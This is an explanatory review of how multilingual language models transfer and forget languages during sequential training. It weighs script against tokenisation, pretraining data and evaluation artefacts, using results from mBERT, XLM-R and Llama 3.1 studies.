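# Writing systems and unequal forgetting and transfer in multilingual language models

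## How one model holds many languages, and how it can lose them

A multilingual language model is a single neural network trained on text in many languages, and it applies some of what it learns in one language to others. Several studies report that, compared with languages in Latin script, languages in non-Latin scripts gain less from training in other languages and lose more of their performance when a model is trained further.

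Khelli, Cahyawijaya and colleagues drew that conclusion in *What Causes Knowledge Loss in Multilingual Language Models?* (2025) after training a model on 52 languages, one after another. *Continually Adding New Languages to Multilingual Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern for Thai and Hindi in larger and more recent models. Neither result settles whether the script itself causes the loss. Languages with non-Latin scripts often also have less training text, words split into more pieces, and grammar unlike that of English, and any of these could produce the same pattern.

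### One network, one vocabulary

A language model contains a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, developers give it ordinary, unlabeled text with pieces missing and have it guess the missing pieces. After each batch of guesses, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the right answers more probable. A multilingual model is trained the same way on text from many languages, and it uses the same weights for all of them.

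This research often uses two such models, Multilingual BERT (mBERT) and XLM-R. Google trained mBERT on the Wikipedias of 104 languages. Its input doesn't mark which language a sentence is in, and nothing in its training explicitly pushes a sentence and its translation towards similar internal representations (Pires, Schlinger and Garrette, 2019, *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*). Facebook trained XLM-R on more than two terabytes of web text in 100 languages (Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019, *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*).

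Both are encoders. An encoder turns a passage into lists of numbers, and a small added layer turns those numbers into labels, such as the topic of a request or whether a word is a place name. The generative models behind today's chatbots write text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Encoders are old by the standards of the field, but they take little computing power to retrain (the smaller XLM-R has about 270 million weights), so they suit experiments that need dozens of training runs. Findings from them still need to be checked on generative models such as Meta's Llama 3.1 or Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, the two that *Continually Adding New Languages* used.

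Adding languages to a network of fixed size also leaves less capacity for each one. Conneau and colleagues trained models of the same size on different numbers of languages and tested whether they could tell if one sentence follows from another. Going from 7 to 15 languages improved scores, especially for languages with little text. Scores fell beyond 15, and average accuracy went from 71.8% with 7 languages to 67.7% with 100. Widening the network made up for the loss in the 30-language model, but not in the 100-language model.

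Languages also compete for vocabulary. Before a model processes text, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens, each an entry in a fixed list, and the model learns a separate set of numbers for every entry. XLM-R has one list of 250,000 tokens for all its languages. Developers build such a list from a sample of text. Strings that occur often in the sample get their own entries, while rarer words have to be pieced together from fragments, sometimes from single characters. If the sample contains little text in some script, few of that script's words get their own entries. The model may then receive an English word as one token but its Amharic equivalent as several, each of which also occurs in many unrelated words and carries little meaning by itself.

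### What transfer looks like

For *MTOP*, Li, Arora and colleagues (2020) collected about 100,000 requests of the kind people make to a voice assistant, in six languages. For "call my mom", a model has to identify the intent (to place a call) and mark "mom" as the person to call. When the team trained XLM-R only on labelled English requests and tested it on Spanish ones, it identified the intent correctly 93.5% of the time, compared with 95.2% for a version trained on labelled Spanish requests. XLM-R had seen plenty of Spanish in pretraining, but the English-trained version had seen no labelled Spanish requests, so nearly all of its skill at the task transferred from English. Researchers call this cross-lingual transfer, and describe it as "zero-shot" when the model is given no labelled examples in the target language.

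A stricter score counts a request as correct only if the intent and every marked word are right. On that score the languages separate.

| Language | Script | Trained on English only | Trained on the language itself | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Latin | 69.1% | 81.6% | 12.5 |
| German | Latin | 64.0% | 76.9% | 12.9 |
| French | Latin | 65.4% | 79.4% | 14.0 |
| Hindi | Devanagari | 55.0% | 76.8% | 21.8 |
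| Thai | Thai | 43.8% | 73.8% | 30.0 |

The two non-Latin languages have the two largest gaps, but five languages are too few to show that script is the cause. The three Latin-script languages are all European, related to English and well supplied with data. Thai also rarely puts spaces between words, and Li and colleagues found it much more sensitive than Spanish to how the text is split.

The size of the gap also depends on the model. *Evaluating the Cross-Lingual Effectiveness of Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2019) used an older set of requests in English, Spanish and Thai. After training on English, mBERT identified the intent of 69.2% of Spanish requests and 43.4% of Thai ones. An encoder taken from a translation system, with the same English training, scored 93.6% and 89.6%. The gap between Spanish and Thai fell from about 26 points to 4, even though the Thai script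 was the same in both runs.

Pires and colleagues suggest that transfer between languages happens, even though pretraining doesn't explicitly train for it, because some tokens, such as numerals and web addresses, are common to all languages. These tokens have to be represented in one shared space, so they pull the tokens around them into it, and the effect spreads to other tokens. If so, languages in the same script should gain more from one another, because they have more tokens in common.

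Transfer between languages doesn't require a shared script. When Pires and colleagues trained mBERT to mark parts of speech in Urdu, which uses Arabic script, it also marked 91% of words correctly in Hindi, a close relative, although the training data contained no labelled words in Devanagari. When trained on English, the model marked 87.1% of words correctly in Bulgarian, which uses Cyrillic, and 85.9% in Spanish, but only 49.4% in Japanese. Pires and colleagues suspect that word order explains the lower Japanese score, because English and Bulgarian put the verb before the object and Japanese puts it after.

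Generative models also transfer unevenly between languages. *A Post-trainer's Guide to Multilingual Training Data* (2025) compared two sets of training examples, one in English, Spanish and French, the other in English, Chinese and Japanese. Performance in Spanish, French and Portuguese rose in much the same way with either set, but Japanese, Chinese, Korean and Arabic, as a group, needed the set with Chinese and Japanese to improve. Both sets contained 10,000 English examples, which weakens the comparison because the Latin-script languages always had help from a language in their own script.

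Transfer can also do harm. If a model trained first on other languages ends up worse at Thai than a model trained on Thai alone, the earlier training has hurt its Thai, and researchers call this negative transfer.

### Further training and forgetting

Developers usually train a pretrained model further. They may fine-tune it, training it on a particular task or on examples of the answers they want, as with the English requests above. Or they may continue pretraining it on raw text, usually to add a language or strengthen a weak one. Both kinds of training change weights that the model's other languages also depend on.

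With an adapter, developers limit the change by freezing the original weights and training a small set of additional ones. In the most common design, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the model uses W + BA wherever it previously used a table of weights W. Training changes only B and A, two long, thin tables whose product has the same shape as W. In the smaller XLM-R, a typical table measures 768 by 768 and holds 589,824 numbers. With a thickness, or rank, of 32, B and A together hold 49,152, a twelfth as many. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly, which protects whatever the model could do before. But if developers train one shared adapter on several languages in turn, it can still lose the earlier ones.

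Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of performance on something a model learned earlier, caused by later training. When a model trains only on Thai, the algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce errors in Thai without accounting for errors in Hindi. Training on all the languages together avoids the problem, but developers then need all the old data for every update, and privacy rules or storage costs can rule that out.

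M'hamdi, Ren and May (2022), in *Cross-lingual Continual Learning*, measure forgetting by subtraction. Let R(i, k) be the score on language i after training stage k. The forgetting of language i after stage j is its best earlier score minus its score now:

F(i, j) = max{R(i, 1), …, R(i, j − 1)} − R(i, j)

Suppose a model trains on Spanish, then Hindi, then Thai, with these invented scores:

| | Spanish | Hindi | Thai |
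|---|---|---|---|
| After stage 1 (Spanish) | 90 | 60 | 45 |
| After stage 2 (Hindi) | 86 | 84 | 50 |
| After stage 3 (Thai) | 88 | 75 | 80 |

After stage 2, the forgetting of Spanish is 90 − 86 = 4. After stage 3 it falls to 90 − 88 = 2, because training on Thai restored some of the loss. Hindi fell from a peak of 84 to 75, so its forgetting is 9. Average forgetting is 5.5 after stage 3 and 4.75 across stages 2 and 3, the only stages with an earlier language to forget. If Spanish had risen to 92 after stage 3, its forgetting would have been −2, meaning that later training had improved it. The table also shows transfer. Hindi scored 60 before the model had trained on any Hindi examples. If a model trained on Thai alone scored 78, the 80 in the last row would mean that the earlier languages had added 2 points.

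Measuring forgetting by subtracting scores can distort comparisons between languages. A fall from 90 to 80 and a fall from 40 to 30 are both 10 points, but the model retains 89% of its earlier performance in the first case and 75% in the second. Languages with little data often start with low scores, which leaves them fewer points to lose. Ranking languages by points lost can therefore make their losses look milder than ranking them by the percentage retained.

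### Script and resources are separate things

"Non-Latin" covers systems that have little in common. Comrie's *Writing Systems*, a chapter of the World Atlas of Language Structures, sorts scripts by what a basic sign stands for. In an alphabet, such as Latin, Greek or Cyrillic, each basic sign stands for one vowel or consonant. An abjad, such as the Hebrew or Arabic script, normally leaves out vowels, so the same two Hebrew letters can spell *po* ("here") or *pe* ("mouth"). In an abugida, such as Thai, Devanagari or the Ethiopic script of Amharic, the basic sign is a consonant, and a mark attached to it gives the vowel. Bright's *A Matter of Typology* (2000) places the abugida between the alphabet and the syllabary, which has one sign per syllable. A logographic script has signs for units of meaning, so Chinese uses different characters for *hú* ("lake") and *hú* ("pot"), even though they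 sound identical. Japanese mixes logographic characters with syllabic ones.

A low-resource language is one with little digital text or labelled data, whatever its script and however many people speak it. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (2020), by Joshi and colleagues, sorted languages into classes by how much of each they have. *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022) reproduces the counts, which run from 2,191 languages in the bottom class to 7 in the top one. English and Japanese are in the top class. Russian and Hindi are in the next class down, two classes above Zulu and Irish, which use Latin letters.

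Combining the two distinctions gives four groups. The figures in the table come from *MASSIVE* (FitzGerald, Hench and colleagues, 2022), a set of assistant requests in 51 languages. They show the share of intents that XLM-R identified after training only on English requests. The set does not include Yoruba or Shan (a language of Myanmar with a script related to Burmese).

| | High-resource | Low-resource |
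|---|---|---|
| **Latin script** | Spanish 78.8% | Swahili 46.6%; Yoruba |
| **Non-Latin script** | Russian 81.3%; Chinese 61.9%; Japanese 44.8% | Amharic 51.9%; Shan |

Russian does at least as well as Spanish here, and Swahili, which uses Latin script, does worse than Amharic. Welsh and Javanese, also in Latin script, score about 47%. The Chinese and Japanese figures are hard to interpret because FitzGerald and colleagues put spaces between adjacent characters in those languages. This broke up the longer tokens the model had learned in pretraining, and they consider it a likely major cause of the steep drop in Japanese when a model trains on English alone. The spacing may also affect other Chinese and Japanese results on this dataset, including the finding by Khelli and colleagues that these two languages did worst in their forgetting experiment. Greek, which has a non-Latin alphabet, was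 among the languages that did best in that experiment.

A study that compares the average Latin-script language with the average non-Latin one may therefore measure the effect of training data instead of script. Its Latin group will usually be full of languages with a lot of text, such as Spanish, French, German and Dutch, and that could account for the entire gap between the groups. FitzGerald and colleagues found that Latin-script languages did best overall, which they call unsurprising given how much pretraining text those languages have. To isolate the effect of script, researchers have to compare languages with similar amounts of text, such as Russian and Spanish or Amharic and Swahili, and even these pairs differ in grammar and in their distance from English.

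The same confusion weakens the fairness argument. A particular model may work less well for Japanese speakers, but a company that wants to build a good Japanese model can find enough text. Yoruba speakers lack such a supply, even though they write in Latin letters. Counting disadvantage by script alone would place Japanese speakers among the worst off and leave out Yoruba speakers. The remedies also differ. More room for Ethiopic characters in a tokeniser could help Amharic but would do nothing for Swahili, which needs more text.

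Researchers have three main explanations for the unequal losses and gains. The first is the script, since languages with no characters in common give a model fewer points of contact. Consistent with this, *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) measured more influence between languages after rewriting seven of them in Latin letters. The second is the tokeniser, which cuts some scripts into so many small pieces that the model has poorer material to learn from and retain. The third is the pretraining data, since a model trained on little text in a language has a weak grasp of it from the start. In *MASSIVE*, the amount of pretraining text correlated with XLM-R's English-only intent scores at 0.58.

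## Forgetting when languages are learned one after another

The claim that models forget languages in non-Latin scripts more easily goes back to two studies. M'hamdi and colleagues trained mBERT on six languages in turn, and Khelli and colleagues trained XLM-R on 52. Both used older encoders, so their results don't describe current systems. The six-language study tracked how far each language's score fell after later training. The 52-language study mainly tracked the average score across languages when the model trained on a new one, which is a poor basis for saying which languages a model forgets.

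### Six languages in six orders

M'hamdi and colleagues used *MTOP*, a dataset of requests to assistants in English, German, French, Spanish, Hindi and Thai. They measured accuracy on identifying each request's intent and F1 on slot filling, which means marking the words that give the request's details. F1 combines precision (the share of the model's marks that are correct) with recall (the share of the correct marks that the model found).

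The model has five later stages in which to forget the first language it learns and none in which to forget the last, so the team used six training orders that put every language in every position exactly once. The table gives each language's average forgetting in points. "Plain" means sequential training without any measure to protect earlier languages. "Old data kept" means that the model trained again on all the earlier languages at every stage.

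| | Intents, plain | Intents, old data kept | Slots, plain | Slots, old data kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.06 | 0.12 | 3.91 | 1.12 |
| French | 1.30 | 0.19 | 2.80 | 0.64 |
| Spanish | 1.49 | 0.15 | 2.94 | 0.96 |
| German | 1.52 | 0.31 | 3.64 | 1.21 |
| Hindi | 2.90 | 0.04 | 6.48 | 1.13 |
| Thai | 5.51 | 0.28 | 8.85 | 0.77 |

Under plain training, Thai lost about four times as many points on intents as the average Latin-script language, and Hindi about twice as many. These gaps are far larger than the margins of error. On slots, the margins are wider, and Hindi's overlaps with English's. The margins come mainly from resampling the test sentences, so they capture little of the variation that would come from retraining the model. However, the team repeated its key experiments with three random starting points and found the same overall trends.

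Thai and Hindi showed the most forgetting in this experiment, but their scripts may not be the reason. If script made no difference, the two languages with non-Latin scripts would still rank as the two most forgotten by chance one time in 15.

The groups also differ in how closely their languages are related to others in the set. After Spanish, much of the model's training is on English, French and German, and training on French may well refresh some Spanish. Thai has no relative in the set, and Hindi has only distant ones. M'hamdi and colleagues describe the two as "script-isolated", but they are isolated in vocabulary and grammar too. Adding Lao (a close relative of Thai with its own script) and Marathi (which shares Devanagari with Hindi) would help to separate the effects of script from those of relatedness. The pattern isn't peculiar to mBERT, since Thai and Hindi also retained less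 than other languages in the generative models of *Continually Adding New Languages*.

### When the model keeps its old data

Keeping the old data reduced forgetting on intents to between 0.04 and 0.31 points. Hindi, the second worst under plain training, had the least forgetting. One model can evidently retain all six languages. The unequal losses came from training on later languages without the earlier ones.

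Keeping everything is expensive. The full set of stages took about 47 hours on the team's hardware, against a little over three for plain sequential training. Cheaper methods closed less of the gap:

- **Replay** stores some old examples and mixes them into later training. With 6,000 stored per language, forgetting on intents was 0.53 to 0.87 points for the Latin-script languages, 1.13 for Hindi and 2.19 for Thai. Everyone gained, but Thai still lost about three times as much as the Latin-script average. A store of only 750 examples per language cut average forgetting from 2.93 to 1.97.
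- **Elastic weight consolidation** stores no examples. It penalises changes to weights that seem important for earlier languages. Here it did nothing useful, and Thai lost 5.62 points.
- **A separate copy of mBERT for each language**, with only the final labelling layer in common, brought forgetting down to between 0.33 and 0.46 points for all six. It needs about six times as many weights. It also gave up nearly all transfer to languages the model hadn't trained on, because those fall back on an untouched copy of mBERT.

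### Why Thai first is the worst order

The order of training made a large difference. Average forgetting on intents was 1.52 points when the model started with English and ended with Thai, and 5.52 points when it went through the same languages in reverse. Final accuracy, averaged over all six languages, was 92.06% in the first order and 88.80% in the reverse order.

M'hamdi and colleagues call the first order "high to low resource", but "resource" here refers only to the number of labelled examples in *MTOP*. Spanish ranks second from the bottom, with 10,934 training examples to Thai's 10,759. Although the two languages had almost the same amount of fine-tuning data, forgetting was nearly four times as great for Thai.

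To test whether data size explained the order effect, the team cut every language to 9,219 training examples and ran all six orders again.

| Order of training | Original data | Equal data | Thai's share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, German, French, Hindi, Spanish, Thai | 1.52 | 1.25 | 0% |
| Spanish, Hindi, English, German, Thai, French | 2.62 | 1.68 | 4% |
| Hindi, English, Spanish, Thai, French, German | 2.97 | 1.83 | 9% |
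| German, French, Thai, Spanish, English, Hindi | 2.32 | 1.08 | 16% |
| French, Thai, German, English, Hindi, Spanish | 2.63 | 2.70 | 26% |
| Thai, Spanish, Hindi, French, German, English | 5.52 | 5.81 | 46% |

With equal fine-tuning data, the gap between the English-first order and its reverse grew slightly, from 4.00 points to 4.56. M'hamdi and colleagues conclude that the amount of data isn't the cause and suspect something in pretraining or the languages themselves.

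Part of the effect is simply arithmetic, as the last column shows. After each stage, the forgetting score averages over the languages trained earlier. After stage 2 there is only one such language, so it makes up the whole average. It then makes up a half, a third, a quarter and a fifth. Across the five stages, the first language's share is

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) / 5 ≈ 0.46

and the last language's share is zero. Starting with Thai puts nearly half the weight on the language that forgets most, and ending with Thai leaves it out entirely.

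Multiplying each language's average forgetting by its share gives about 1.4 points for the English-first order and 3.5 for the Thai-first one, a difference roughly half as large as the measured gap. The rest probably arises because the model forgets Thai even more than usual when five other languages follow it. Equalising the data changes neither the weights in the average nor the model's tendency to forget Thai, so there was little reason to expect the gap to close. It also doesn't correct for the unequal amounts of text in each language that mBERT saw in pretraining.

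In the equal-data runs, the Hindi-first and German-first orders reached a final accuracy of about 96%, while the other four orders ended between 86% and 90%. The team doesn't explain this difference. It doesn't affect the comparison between the English-first and Thai-first orders, but the figures for the Hindi-first and German-first runs may not be comparable with the rest.

### What each language gained

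The same experiment also provides evidence on whether non-Latin languages receive less transfer from the other languages. M'hamdi and colleagues measured transfer to a language before the model had trained on it and just after.

Before the model had trained on a given language, training on other languages raised its slot-filling F1 in that language by 44 to 48 points for the four Latin-script languages, but by only 19 for Hindi and 12 for Thai, compared with an mBERT that had no training on the task. Someone building a Thai assistant without labelled Thai requests would get little help from the other five languages.

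Latin-script languages transfer better zero-shot in this study, but it is doubtful that they still do once the model has trained on labelled examples in the target language. Training on earlier languages raised Thai's slot score by 2.5 points over a model trained on Thai alone, the largest gain of any language. French gained 2.0, German 1.7, English 1.2, Spanish 0.5 and Hindi 0.2. The margins of error are close to a point, so the exact ranking means little, but there is no sign that Thai benefits less than the others.

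### Forward and backward transfer

*Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Massively Multilingual Continual Learning* (Winata, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar study that preceded the 52-language one. It used XLM-R and the 51 languages then in *MASSIVE*, and it defined two measures that Khelli and colleagues later adopted.

*Backward transfer* is the difference between a language's score near the end of the sequence and its score just after the model trained on it, averaged over languages. Negative values mean forgetting. *Forward transfer* is the average score on the languages later in the sequence, measured after each stage.

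The invented example from the previous section, with training on Spanish, then Hindi, then Thai, shows how backward and forward transfer are calculated. Spanish scored 90 just after its own stage and 88 at the end, a change of −2. Hindi went from 84 to 75, a change of −9. Backward transfer is the average of these changes, −5.5. The published formula stops one language before the end, while this example runs to the last one. For forward transfer, Hindi and Thai averaged 52.5 after the Spanish stage, and Thai scored 50 after the Hindi stage, so the result is the average of those two figures, 51.25. Forward transfer is a score level, not a gain, so it would be well above zero even if the earlier languages had added very little.

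Winata and colleagues found a backward transfer of −3.15 on intents, −7.92 on slots, and −16.90 on finding names of people and places in text. The six-language study also found more forgetting on slot filling than on intents.

These losses depend heavily on how the model is trained. Lowering the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) for each new language cut the slot figure to −5.20. Also using stored examples to block harmful updates cut it to −2.48. Training on languages from the same family one after another worked no better than a random order on the name-finding task. This counts somewhat against the suggestion that related languages refresh one another, although the test measured only the average over all languages. The study gives no results by script.

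### Fifty-two languages, five ways of training

Khelli and colleagues used only slot filling, on a version of *MASSIVE* with 52 language entries, two of which are Mandarin (in simplified and traditional characters). The dataset contains translations of the same requests, with about 11,500 training examples per language, so content and the amount of fine-tuning data differ little between languages.

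The team compared five training methods. Joint training uses all the languages at once. Sequential training uses one language at a time and updates every weight. Two methods use LoRA adapters. One trains a single shared adapter on the languages in sequence, and the other trains a separate adapter for each language. The fifth method trains a complete separate model for each language. The table also splits the results by what the team calls vitality, which combines speaker numbers, available data and digital presence. For each adapter method, the table shows the results at the LoRA rank that scored best.

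| Method | All languages | Low vitality | Middle | High vitality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 75.03 | 75.42 | 75.84 | 72.63 |
| Separate adapters | 73.16 | 73.82 | 74.26 | 69.73 |
| Separate models | 72.98 | 73.66 | 74.11 | 69.43 |
| Sequential training | 66.16 | 65.70 | 67.65 | 63.46 |
| One shared adapter, in sequence | 61.26 | 60.55 | 63.37 | 57.48 |

Sequential training scored about nine F1 points lower than joint training. A shared adapter scored even lower, with an F1 of 60 to 61 depending on its rank, because each new language overwrites what the adapter learned from earlier ones.

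The smallest adapter, with 5.36 million trainable weights, scored 74.19 when it learned all the languages together and 60.24 when it learned them in sequence. Making it eight times larger didn't help in either case, so the forgetting isn't due to a lack of capacity. Using a separate adapter for each language avoids forgetting, because training on one language never changes another's weights. These adapters scored up to 73.16, but at that setting the 52 of them total 2.2 billion weights, eight times the size of XLM-R itself. Each adapter also gains nothing from training on the other languages, which may be why separate adapters scored lower than joint training.

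So far this is about languages in general. The headline about scripts rests on a further pair of measures.

### What the backward measure records

Khelli and colleagues introduced "multi-hop" versions of forward and backward transfer to follow effects over several stages. Let P(k) be the average score, after stage k, on the languages trained so far. For a language trained at stage i and a distance of h stages, or hops:

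forward = P(i + h) − P(i − 1)

backward = P(i) − P(i − h − 1)

They then average these differences. They define the backward measure as the effect that training on one language has on those learned h stages earlier, but in their analysis they treat it as a sign of how well a language "receives" and retains knowledge. On that reading, the strongly negative values for Chinese and Japanese mean that these languages are especially vulnerable to forgetting.

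The formula doesn't support that reading. It includes no scores from after stage i, so it can't measure how training on later languages affected the language trained at stage i. If the average score is 72 before the model trains on Chinese and 66 afterwards, the backward score of Chinese at zero hops is −6. This is a drop in the average across all the languages, presumably caused mostly by lower scores in languages other than Chinese. Finding out whether the model later forgot Chinese would require tracking the Chinese score itself through the later stages, as M'hamdi and colleagues did for Thai and Hindi.

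The forward measure doesn't separate a language's role as a "donor" from its role as a "receiver" either. At zero hops, both formulas reduce to P(i) − P(i − 1), so the two scores are the same number. At longer distances, both scores mix the effect of one language with those of its neighbours in the sequence.

If the team computed what its formulas describe, the result supports the claim that training on Chinese or Japanese tends to lower the average score across languages. Other parts of the study support this too. In the first training order, simplified Chinese came 18th, and scores fell in many languages after the model trained on it. The team calls such languages "destructive". But the abstract of the published paper makes a different claim, that languages in non-Latin scripts are themselves "more susceptible to catastrophic forgetting".

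The results for German show how much a language's neighbours in the training order can matter. German appeared to be the most helpful language on the simple measure of change in the average, but it didn't rank high on the backward measure over longer distances. Khelli and colleagues suggest that it may have come before languages that cause a lot of forgetting. The published orders point to a slightly different explanation. In two of the five, German came directly after such a language, following Japanese in the first order and simplified Chinese in the third. No other language followed Chinese or Japanese more than once. If the average drops sharply at one stage and partly recovers at the next, the recovery counts in favour of whichever language was trained at that next stage.

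The orders are less balanced than in the six-language study. With 52 entries and only five orders, each language can appear in only a few positions, and simplified Chinese never came earlier than 18th. In the fifth order, the team deliberately put the destructive languages near the end instead of placing them at random.

### Spaces between characters

Chinese and Japanese may also stand out because of how the dataset formats their text. Slot filling in *MASSIVE* assigns labels to units separated by spaces, so FitzGerald and colleagues put spaces between characters in Chinese and Japanese, the only languages they treated this way.

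Their results for XLM-R trained on all the languages together suggest how much the spacing costs:

| | Slots (F1) | Intents (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all languages | 73.6 | 85.1% |
| Japanese | 63.3 | 83.9% |
| Chinese, traditional | 68.7 | 83.0% |
| Chinese, simplified | 70.0 | 84.9% |
| Thai | 83.5 | 84.7% |
| Burmese | 79.0 | 83.6% |
| Khmer | 77.9 | 77.2% |

Japanese is ten points below average on slots but only about one point below on intents, so the model was much worse at labelling Japanese requests character by character than at identifying their meaning.

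Spacing seems to distort the Thai slot score in the opposite direction, by raising it. Spaces are optional in Thai, and the people who prepared the data tended to put them around the words the model would have to mark. FitzGerald and colleagues note that the model can learn from this. Thai has the highest slot score of any language, above English at 78.7, and Burmese and Khmer also do unusually well on slots. Spacing may partly explain the high scores in these languages and the low one in Japanese.

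Khelli and colleagues don't describe how they split Chinese and Japanese text. If they followed the dataset's original practice, training on either language would have required the model to label single characters, which it didn't have to do for any other language in the set. That could disturb what it had learned about labelling whole words and lower the average. After training on simplified Chinese, performance improved in Japanese but fell in most other languages. The team attributes this to the Chinese characters that Japanese uses, but the artificial spacing that the two languages would have shared could also explain it.

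Both explanations could be true. Repeating the experiment with Japanese and Chinese text split into words would show how much of the effect remains. So would repeating it on intent classification, which doesn't require a label for each character.

### Scripts, resources and a missing test

The results that Khelli and colleagues report don't divide neatly by script. Norwegian, Catalan, Portuguese and Greek have the best backward scores. Greek shares few letters with the other three, so a language with a non-Latin script can evidently still score well in this setup. Khelli and colleagues attribute the advantage of Latin script to the pieces of words that its languages share, but they didn't test this, and it is hard to explain Greek's high score that way. Chinese and Japanese do worst, and Thai, Hindi, Khmer and Arabic also score poorly. These languages' scripts work in very different ways,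 and several of the languages have little in common beyond not using Latin letters.

A shortage of data doesn't explain why Chinese and Japanese are at the bottom of the ranking, because both are high-resource languages. This seems to hold more broadly in the table of training methods, where low-vitality languages don't have the lowest scores under any method. But a low score doesn't necessarily mean a large loss, because high-vitality languages, including Chinese and Japanese with their low slot scores, are already the weakest group in joint training and with separate models, where no forgetting can occur.

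Sequential scores are lower than joint scores by 9.7 points for low-vitality languages, 8.2 for the middle group and 9.2 for the high-vitality group. Compared with separate models, the losses are 8.0, 6.5 and 6.0. Low-vitality languages lose the most in both comparisons, though only by a small margin in the first. The apparently favorable result for under-served languages mostly reflects the groups' different starting scores.

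Neither study reports a significance test by script. M'hamdi and colleagues ran many tests, but these compare training methods. Khelli and colleagues infer their pattern from heat maps and give no averages for Latin-script and non-Latin-script languages. Their dataset would allow a proper comparison, with 29 entries in Latin script and 23 in others. The comparison would have to use each language's own losses and account for pretraining text, artificial spacing and position in the sequence.

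## Which languages lose most when large models are adapted or compressed

When researchers retrained all the weights of a generative model to add a language in Latin script, the model lost nearly all its measurable skill in Hindi and Thai on one test, but much less in Spanish, French and German. The gap didn't appear when they added Urdu, and it mostly disappeared when they trained small adapters instead. The pattern from the older encoders therefore holds in larger models only under some conditions.

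### Adding one language to Llama 3.1

In *Continually Adding New Languages to Multilingual Language Models*, Owodunni and Kumar added Galician, Swahili or Urdu to Llama 3.1 8B, which supports eight languages. Six of the eight use Latin script, and the other two are Hindi and Thai. Galician is closely related to Spanish and Portuguese and shares their script. Swahili also uses Latin script but has no relatives among the eight. Urdu is very close to Hindi but uses a Perso-Arabic script.

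Each run continued pretraining on about 1.2 billion tokens of one new language, with no text in the old ones. One of the tests was XNLI, in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Random guessing scores about 33.3%. The table shows accuracy after training all the weights. The figures in brackets show how much of its accuracy above chance the model lost in each language.

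| | Before | Galician added | Swahili added | Urdu added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 54.9 | 50.9 (19%) | 52.9 (9%) | 49.9 (23%) |
| Spanish | 51.3 | 47.3 (22%) | 44.4 (38%) | 34.9 (92%) |
| German | 52.1 | 43.2 (47%) | 41.3 (57%) | 37.1 (80%) |
| French | 50.1 | 40.8 (55%) | 44.5 (33%) | 35.9 (85%) |
| Hindi | 49.0 | 33.9 (96%) | 34.2 (95%) | 35.8 (84%) |
| Thai | 47.4 | 33.8 (97%) | 35.0 (88%) | 36.4 (78%) |

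After the model was trained on Galician, its accuracy fell from 51.33% to 47.31% in Spanish and from 48.96% to 33.90% in Hindi, leaving Hindi no better than guessing. Training on Swahili did similar damage to Hindi and Thai. Hindi began only about a point behind French, so a weak start doesn't explain its drop.

A test in which the model picks the right ending for a short story gave a similar result. Galician training lowered Spanish from 70.75 to 65.39 and Hindi from 64.46 to 48.91, where guessing gets 50. (The published starting score for Hindi is identical to the one for Galician, so one of them may be a copying error.)

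Urdu training produced a different pattern. Hindi did no better than German, even though Hindi is closely related to Urdu, and Spanish lost the most. One possible explanation is that a model retains an old language better when it shares a script with the new one. Spanish, German and French share the Latin script with Galician and Swahili, but none of the six languages in the table shares a script with Urdu. If so, Hindi and Thai did badly in the first two runs because the new language used a different script, rather than because of any inherent fragility. Training on Nepali would test this. Nepali uses Devanagari, as Hindi does, so Hindi should then lose less than Spanish.

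### Scores with no room to fall

The Urdu results are weaker evidence than they look because of a floor effect. Every language except English ended within four points of chance, and a test can't measure further losses once a model is guessing. When scores end near chance, the size of a loss depends mostly on the starting score, so the test may have missed real differences between languages.

A floor effect also explains an apparent contradiction of the script pattern. In XCOPA, the model reads a short statement and picks which of two sentences is its more likely cause or effect, so guessing gets 50%. After full training on Swahili, Spanish fell from 81.4 to 57.4, while Thai fell only from 57.6 to 55.6. Thai had started just 7.6 points above chance, so it had little to lose. With 500 questions, the margin of error on a score like that is about four points either way, twice Thai's measured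 loss, so these scores can't show whether the model forgot Thai.

Sharing a script with the new training language evidently doesn't guarantee protection against forgetting. After training on another language in Latin script, Spanish lost about three quarters of its margin above chance, and Italian fell from 72.6 to 54.2.

Floor effects also distort the percentage of a score that a model retains, and can make severe forgetting look moderate. After Galician training, the model retained 69% of its original XNLI score in Hindi, but it would have retained 68% by guessing every answer. Comparisons between languages are safer when they subtract the guessing score first and when every language starts well above it.

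Owodunni and Kumar also used PAWS-X, which tests whether a model can tell if two sentences mean the same thing. PAWS-X includes neither Hindi nor Thai, so it provides no evidence about either language. The paper's summary table has a PAWS-X column labelled Hindi, but that column contains the French scores from the full results.

### The same Urdu text in Llama and Qwen

Urdu was hard for Llama to learn, and training on it damaged the model's other languages. Full training raised Llama's XNLI score in Urdu only from 36.4 to 39.7, while the same procedure raised the score of Qwen 2.5 7B, a model of similar size, from 34.7 to 45.1. Llama retained least after Urdu training, whereas Qwen retained more after Urdu than after Swahili.

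Owodunni and Kumar attribute the contrast to the tokenisers, since Qwen supports Arabic, whose script is similar to Urdu's. But the models' pretraining data also differ. Both models' initial Urdu scores were close to the floor, so Qwen's may have understated its ability in the language. Whatever the cause, the damage from adding a language in a particular script depends on the model.

### Training fewer weights

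The main proposal in *Continually Adding New Languages* is LayRA (layer-selective LoRA). It builds on earlier evidence suggesting that a multilingual model's first layers handle a text in its own language, the middle layers work in something close to English, and the last layers convert the result back. LayRA therefore freezes the middle of the network, puts small adapters in the first ten layers and the last two, and retrains the parts that turn tokens into numbers and back.

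The next table shows how many XNLI points Llama lost on average. In each cell, the first figure is for German, Spanish and French, and the second is for Hindi and Thai.

| Weights trained | Galician added | Swahili added | Urdu added |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7.4 / 14.3 | 7.7 / 13.6 | 15.2 / 12.1 |
| First and last layers, in full | 5.1 / 10.8 | 5.0 / 8.4 | 14.2 / 11.3 |
| Adapters in every layer (LoRA) | 2.2 / 2.9 | 2.6 / 2.5 | 5.0 / 7.2 |
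| Adapters in selected layers (LayRA) | 1.9 / 0.9 | 2.3 / 1.6 | 3.8 / 5.5 |

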